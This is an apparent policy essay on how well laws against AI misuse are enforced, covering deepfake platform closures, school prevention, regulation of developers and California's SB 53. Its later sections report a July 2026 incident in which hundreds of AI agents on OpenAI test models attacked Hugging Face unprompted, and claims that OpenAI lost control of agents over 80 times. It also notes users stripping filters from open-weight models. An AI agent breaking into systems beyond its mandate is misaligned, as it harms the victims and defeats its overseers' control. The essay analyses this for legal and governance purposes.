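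The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, while the second had almost no effect. The reduction lasted six weeks at most. More than half of the sites from the first wave returned under new domains, after a median of one day.

Yet the sites that returned lost 80–90% of their visitors. Customers presumably moved to competitors that police had not touched. After an earlier operation in December 2018, in which the FBI seized 15 domains, *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that many alternatives remained.

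Seizures can therefore ruin a business without reducing the crime much. Their effects may still accumulate over time. In online forums, Vu and colleagues found users who had come to feel less safe and some operators who had left the market.

The effect of one of the cheapest measures lasted longer than that of the seizures. Between December 2017 and June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts warning people who looked for these services that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect ended soon after the adverts stopped. Similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

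The warnings may have worked because many customers wrongly believed that the services were legal. Similar warnings could deter people from using nudification tools, particularly in countries where making a deepfake has only recently become a crime. They would do little to stop someone who already knows it is illegal.

Users who form a group can be harder to disperse than customers. In 2022 several internet companies cut off Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment. According to *No Easy Way Out* (2023), its users moved quickly to Telegram, then returned as soon as the forum was available again.

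Deepfakes pose a further problem because images and AI models are files that people can copy, whereas a DDoS service has to keep running to do harm. CivitAI, a site for sharing customised image models, banned deepfake models of real people in 2025. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) notes that about 5,000 of them reportedly turned up on Hugging Face, a larger model-sharing platform. Anyone who had already downloaded one could keep using it on their own computer.

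### Where users went after MrDeepfakes closed

MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for making and sharing sexual deepfakes, shut down in early May 2025. It said a critical service provider had permanently ended its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, and some people suspect a connection.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happened next on three other sites: the message board 4chan and two large pornography forums it leaves unnamed. It counts new posts, new contributors and requests for deepfakes each week from November 2024 to September 2025.

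To estimate what would have happened without the vote and the closure, they used a method called synthetic control. For each site, they made a weighted combination of activity in sections for other kinds of pornography, choosing the weights so that it matched deepfake activity as closely as possible before the events. They then compared this combination with actual deepfake activity afterwards. If a site became busier overall, both would rise, so a gap between them should reflect something specific to deepfakes.

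Deepfake activity did not show a lasting fall on any of the sites. It stayed at or above the level the researchers had predicted, with prolonged increases in posts or requests and, in some cases, new contributors. The researchers also found no sign that the sites were taking deepfakes down. They conclude that users knew about the law but weren't deterred by it.

The study is good evidence that when one big site closes, its users still have other places to go. It is weaker evidence that total activity held steady, because it measured how much activity the three sites gained but not how much was lost when MrDeepfakes closed. If only half of MrDeepfakes' users moved elsewhere, the other sites would grow while the total shrank.

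AI tools also improved during those months, which could have increased deepfake posts without affecting other pornography. If so, the comparison would overstate how much the closure increased deepfake posts. On one of the unnamed forums, activity began to rise before either event.

The study also provides little evidence about enforcement. When it ended in September 2025, platforms had more than seven months left to comply with the takedown duty, and no court had convicted anyone under the Act. People on these forums had seen Congress pass a law, but the FBI had not yet arrested men for posting the same kind of albums. Repeating the study around the arrests of May 2026 would test deterrence much better.

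### Laws as statements of norms

Even a law that prosecutors rarely use can change behaviour by making clear that something is wrong. Some people who never worry about the police will still stop doing something once it is a crime. A law also gives other institutions a reason to act. According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, AI companies and service providers began changing their policies before the Take It Down Act became law. It can also matter to a victim that a police officer or head teacher has to call what happened a crime and not a prank.

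The argument that laws change attitudes is strongest where people are unsure what is acceptable. Surveys in several countries find that large majorities already condemn making and sharing sexual deepfakes, so a new law can do little to change their views. Some respondents are more tolerant of people who only watch. South Korea's ban on viewing may therefore affect attitudes more than its longer sentences for making deepfakes, although no one seems to have measured this.

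Some offenders may be drawn to the abuse partly because it is forbidden, and telling these men that society disapproves won't achieve much. 백 and 박 cite Telegram rooms where members urged one another to commit crimes together for the thrill of doing something immoral.

If police never enforce a law, people can also conclude that they are free to ignore it. When a girl reports a classmate and nothing happens, the rest of the class learns that the rule doesn't count. The case for passing laws to state norms therefore depends on at least some visible enforcement, especially in places like schools, where people hear what happened.

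### Prevention in schools

Schools are an obvious place to work on prevention, since most deepfake suspects in South Korea are teenagers and the youngest are too young to prosecute. In July 2026 police in Gyeonggi Province dealt with eight boys who had made sexual deepfakes of ten girls at their middle school, according to 서울신문's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026). Four went to prosecutors. The other four were under 14, so police sent them to the juvenile division of the court. The seven-year maximum sentence doesn't deter children that young, because they can't receive it.

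South Korean police plan to send school liaison officers into classrooms and make online material for teenagers. The police will need to do more than repeat that deepfakes are illegal.

백 and 박 recommend lessons that treat students as bystanders. Victims describe messages asking "is this you?" as one of the worst parts of the experience, because each one proves that another person has seen the picture. A student who finds a sexual picture of someone she knows may therefore cause distress by telling her, even if she means to be kind. The lessons would teach students to ask a support centre for advice, or to report the picture to the police or the media regulator themselves, and not to search for it or pass it on.

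Focusing on bystanders makes sense because a boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate often wants his friends to see it. He loses his audience if they refuse to look, and he is much more likely to be caught if they tell a teacher. Because friends are in the group chat from the start, they can make detection more certain in a way that police can't.

Some evidence suggests that bystander training reduces sexual violence, though it doesn't cover deepfakes. In *RCT Testing Bystander Effectiveness to Reduce Violence*, Coker and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 26 Kentucky high schools to receive a programme called Green Dot or carry on as usual. By the third year, students in the Green Dot schools reported committing less sexual violence than students in the other schools. The results rely on what students were willing to admit, and a programme about parties and dating may not work against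 deepfakes, which a boy can make alone with a phone app.

South Korea could test this fairly cheaply. The education ministry could introduce the new lessons in randomly chosen schools a year before the rest. Researchers could then survey students anonymously to see whether fewer in those schools than in the others had made, received or passed on a deepfake.

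## What does the enforcement record mean for AI governance?

Police and courts reach only some of the people who misuse AI, so a strategy that relies mainly on punishing them will leave much of the harm unaddressed. Rules for the companies behind AI tools could address more of it, because there are far fewer companies than users. But someone has to enforce those rules too, and most are too new to have much of an enforcement record.

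### Two strategies

Supporters of use-based regulation would leave AI development largely unregulated and punish misuse, mostly under existing laws. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that new technologies, from the printing press to online deepfakes, have led first to wonder, then to fear and then to legislation. He thinks the resulting rules protect established companies, discourage experiments and replace long-standing legal principles with brittle ones. FBI Director Kash Patel took a similar view of AI models in September 2026, when he told a congressional hearing that the bureau should pursue people who build models to commit crimes, not people who lawfully build a model that a criminal then alters (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

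Upstream regulation puts duties on those who build, host or distribute AI tools. State senator Scott Wiener, one of the best-known American supporters of this approach, wrote *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most powerful ("frontier") AI models. In its opening section, the legislature declares that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

A country can punish both the people who misuse AI and the companies that supply the tools, as England does with deepfakes. The dispute is about which approach countries should mainly rely on.

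The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) offers a useful way to choose between making people pay for harm after it happens and regulating risks in advance. Liability works well when the people creating a risk understand it better than a regulator would. It is also cheaper, since courts act only when something goes wrong. It works badly when the people responsible can escape a lawsuit or can't afford to pay for the damage. Shavell was writing about civil liability, but criminal penalties are just as weak a deterrent to offenders who expect to escape them.

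### When is it enough to punish people afterwards?

Use-based regulation is most realistic when offenders are few, local and known to their victims, such as a boy who passes a fake nude round his school or a man who sends deepfakes to his former partner's colleagues. Police still charge few such offenders, but much of the problem is late searches, long queues and poor treatment of victims, which better funding and practice could improve.

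Distant offenders are a different matter. Many fraudsters are abroad, and hiring more detectives in Leeds would not let police arrest them there.

Case-by-case punishment also fails when there are large numbers of offenders. Suppose 100,000 people in England and Wales use one nudification tool. The Home Office counted 569 charges for intimate image abuse in 2025/26, so at that rate police would need over 170 years to charge them all. Closing the tool might take only one case, though some users would switch to another tool.

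Punishment also comes too late for harm that nobody can undo. A court can jail someone who shared a picture but can't recall every copy. If someone used AI to attack a hospital or a power grid, the harm that a court couldn't undo would be much larger. Rules that apply before any harm is done make the most sense in cases like these, even if police could be sure of finding the culprit.

### Rules for tools and the companies behind them

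Police and prosecutors enforce England's new ban on nudification tools, but the press does not appear to have reported a conviction yet. San Francisco's lawsuit is the best evidence that authorities can close such tools. It relied on a general business-practices law, so a special ban isn't always necessary. Nobody seems to have measured whether people made fewer fake nudes after the sites closed.

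A ban also has to distinguish nudification tools from ordinary image editors that can do the same thing. England partly addresses this problem with a defence for suppliers who took all reasonable steps to prevent misuse. If the supplier is abroad, police still need help from foreign authorities.

Safeguards inside a model include refusing certain requests and removing sexual images from the training data. Developers mostly oversee these themselves, and regulators step in when that fails, as several did over Grok. Safeguards work best on a company's own servers, where it can check each request, close accounts and keep records for police. They work much less well in open-weight models, because users can remove a filter or train the model on the material the developer left out.

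Provenance rules require AI companies to label what their models produce. Under California's AI Transparency Act, the attorney general and local government lawyers can sue large providers that don't comply. There is little evidence that marking reduces the crimes described here. A label doesn't spare the woman in a sexual deepfake much humiliation, and a fraudster can choose a tool that leaves no mark. Marks may be more useful to investigators than to viewers, because police could use a mark that survived uploading to find out which company to ask for the user's records.

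Duties on app stores and payment firms are promising because these companies are few, easy to find and keen to stay in business. Consumer regulators could enforce such duties, although today the companies mostly apply their own rules. The best evidence comes from spam, an older problem. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues found that a handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the medicines, replica goods and software that spam advertised. Persuading a few banks to refuse a seller could therefore do more damage than closing its websites. Sites that take cryptocurrency or make their money from advertising would be harder to reach this way.

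Developer liability would let victims or the state sue a company when its model causes harm. Several cases are testing this under existing law. Florida's suit accuses OpenAI of hiding the risks of its chatbot, ChatGPT, according to the Florida Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that by November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI over alleged harm to users.

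It is too early to say whether such lawsuits make models safer. Liability gives developers a reason to fix problems that no regulator knows about. But if a company had to pay for every misuse of a general image model, it might block many harmless requests. Criminal liability for a user's crime is harder to establish because helping an offender is typically a crime only if the help is intentional, as Just Security explains.

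### Objections to upstream rules

Critics point out that a determined offender can download an open-weight model or use a foreign site, and the evidence on displacement supports them. For example, deepfake models that CivitAI banned reportedly turned up on another platform.

Upstream rules could still prevent some casual abuse, because many offenders may not be determined enough to get around them. A 14-year-old who can make a fake nude in a minute with a phone app may not bother if he first has to install an image model on a computer. Police would then have fewer, more committed offenders to pursue. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it for deepfakes.

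Upstream rules can also restrict lawful speech and research. A federal judge struck down California's law on deceptive election content on free speech grounds. Researchers who test whether a model can produce CSAM could commit a serious crime if it does. xAI also sued California in December 2025 over a law requiring companies to disclose what data they train on, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

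Upstream regulation is still an option, but all of this favours narrow laws. A ban on selling tools designed to undress people is easier to defend than a ban on deceptive pictures, and legislators can exempt authorised testers. They can also address Dickinson's worry about established companies by giving small firms lighter duties. SB 53 does this for developers with revenue below $500 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. But the companies behind nudification tools probably all fall below that threshold, so frontier laws do almost nothing about sexual deepfakes.

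The hardest objection to answer is that upstream rules also need funded enforcers. The FTC has so far enforced the US takedown duty mostly by sending letters. But upstream enforcers have fewer targets. San Francisco sued 16 busy sites in one case, while police have to deal with thousands of separate offences.

### Does any of this apply to a few large developers?

Much of the enforcement record concerns people whom police can't identify. This is rarely a problem with companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have known addresses, can pay large fines and want to stay in business. By Shavell's reasoning, punishing these companies after harm occurs should work better than punishing anonymous users, unless the damage exceeds what even a large company could pay.

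A regulator knows which company to investigate but may not know what happened inside it, and the company can afford more lawyers and engineers than the regulator can.

State laws on frontier models address the information problem by requiring developers to report. The laws in California, New York and Illinois all focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a company's published account of how it will assess and control serious risks. The table compares the enforcement provisions in California and New York.

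| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue | Attorney general only | Attorney general |

According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. A developer that promises less in its framework has fewer ways to incur the last of these penalties.

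The maximum penalty is also very small for companies of this size. Suppose finishing a risk assessment would delay a release by a week and cost the developer $20 million in sales. The developer would save money by breaking the law even if it were certain to pay a $1 million fine. The certainty of punishment seems to deter individuals more than its severity does, but certainty can't make up for a penalty this far below the gain. Bad publicity and repeated violations could raise the cost, and they may matter more than the fine.

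Legislators had considered a maximum of $10 million. They also narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, according to the Assembly analysis. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

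OpenAI asked California's governor to treat companies as compliant with the state's AI safety bill if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025) describes a dispute between OpenAI and a critic who accused the company of trying to weaken the bill. The critic's organisation had three staff, which suggests how unequal the two sides can be.

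The April 2024 version of an earlier bill by Wiener, California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have created a specialist regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' annual reports and charge fees to help pay for its work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Under SB 53, incident reports go to the state's emergency services office, and the attorney general has to enforce the act along with many other laws. New York has put its new oversight office inside its financial regulator.

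SB 53 has little enforcement record so far. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating (Fortune, 2026).

In September another watchdog, the Midas Project, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on losing control of its models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). California does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 in either case.

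SB 53 also did not cover the most serious incident of its first year, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Wiener considers that a mistake, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's narrower definitions are probably the reason, since a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A month after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had once opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

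### California's suit against OpenAI

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. In July 2026, hundreds of them, running on test versions of OpenAI's models, attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have told them to. The company says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both far older than SB 53. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public by saying it tested them securely. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI has admitted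 losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems.

To win on unfair competition, the state has to show an unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice. For deception, it needs to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, but not that OpenAI meant to mislead them or that anyone lost money. This may be the easier claim, because the court can compare what OpenAI said about its testing with what it did.

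The nuisance claim is less certain. The state has to show that OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. The attack had one main victim, so Bonta relies partly on other incidents and on the continuing risk to anything connected to the internet. OpenAI can argue that a risk of future break-ins is not yet an interference. But on both claims, the state only has to meet the civil standard of proof, and it doesn't have to show that anyone intended an attack.

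*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, the surrender of profits, and a court order to make OpenAI change its practices. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control, and $2.5 billion if it counted a misleading statement to each of a million users. The order could matter more than either sum, because it could govern how OpenAI tests its next models.

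Use-based regulators can fairly cite this case as evidence that old laws still work. The state sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and it didn't have to trace anyone. But it has struggled to find out what happened. Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. A stronger reporting duty would have entitled the state from the start to some of the information it sought.

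States can also share the work of enforcement. Fifteen have jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Why criminal law fits AI agents poorly

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors must be able to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026) reported in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not consider a charge under the present law for this kind of attack.

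Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" throughout the published reports, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. American courts can usually hold a company responsible for a crime that an employee commits as part of the job. But an AI agent isn't an employee, and no court has established that its apparent intentions count as the company's.

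Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, argues that companies can no longer claim ignorance after several such attacks. Those attacks help to prove that the companies knew of the risk, but the hacking law requires more than knowledge of a risk. A haulage company that knows some of its lorries will crash doesn't knowingly cause any particular crash.

Recklessness, meaning that someone knew of a serious risk and took it anyway, seems a better fit. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) considers whether the hacking law could reach a company whose AI agents act on their own. The law punishes people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they intentionally accessed the computer. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar limit. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that the Act covers causing an act as well as doing one, but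 prosecutors still have to find a human decision made with the necessary intent.

Legislators could fill the gap by making it an offence to recklessly release or test a dangerous system. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises this possibility for Britain. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares the developer to a tiger's owner who is responsible for leaving the cage unlocked, even though he never wanted the tiger to hurt anyone.

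Such an offence could discourage companies from reporting what goes wrong. California's complaint relies heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures, and a company that fears prosecution may disclose less. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by treating companies that report promptly more leniently and punishing concealment severely. Civil penalties and court orders would probably be enough for most incidents, with criminal charges reserved for companies that ignore or hide a known danger.

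### What lawmakers could attach to a new offence

Police need people to investigate a new offence, so the bill that creates it could include an estimate of the work and the money to pay for it. Suppose a new deepfake offence brings 1,000 extra cases a year, and examiners spend 69 hours per case reviewing devices, the average that Cellebrite's Heather Barnhart gives. The 69,000 hours of work would require about 43 full-time examiners, each working 1,600 hours a year. Many forensic posts in England are already vacant, so the money would have to come early enough to recruit and train people. For rules on developers, fees could cover part of the cost of enforcement, as SB 1047 proposed.

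The same bill could require police to record whether they suspect that AI made the material, using the same definition everywhere, and to follow each case from report to sentence and publish the results. A separate code for victims who withdrew because they had already got the images removed would show how many withdrawals are really failures. SB 53 is a partial model because, from January 2027, it requires California's emergency services office to publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents and the attorney general to report each year, according to ZwillGen.

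Evaluation is easiest to plan before an offence takes effect. If the government can only afford to start in half the police forces, it could choose them at random and fund the others a year later. About 2,200 recorded offences in each group would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the charge rate from 5% to 7%. They would need more offences if the forces differed a lot. The 25 forces in Refuge's data recorded 5,151 offences in the year to June 2025, so researchers might need only one year of cases, plus time for police to finish investigating them.

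Researchers should also survey victims, who gain little from a higher charge rate if the pictures stay online. If the government published its measures of success before the trial began, ministers could not pick the most flattering one afterwards.
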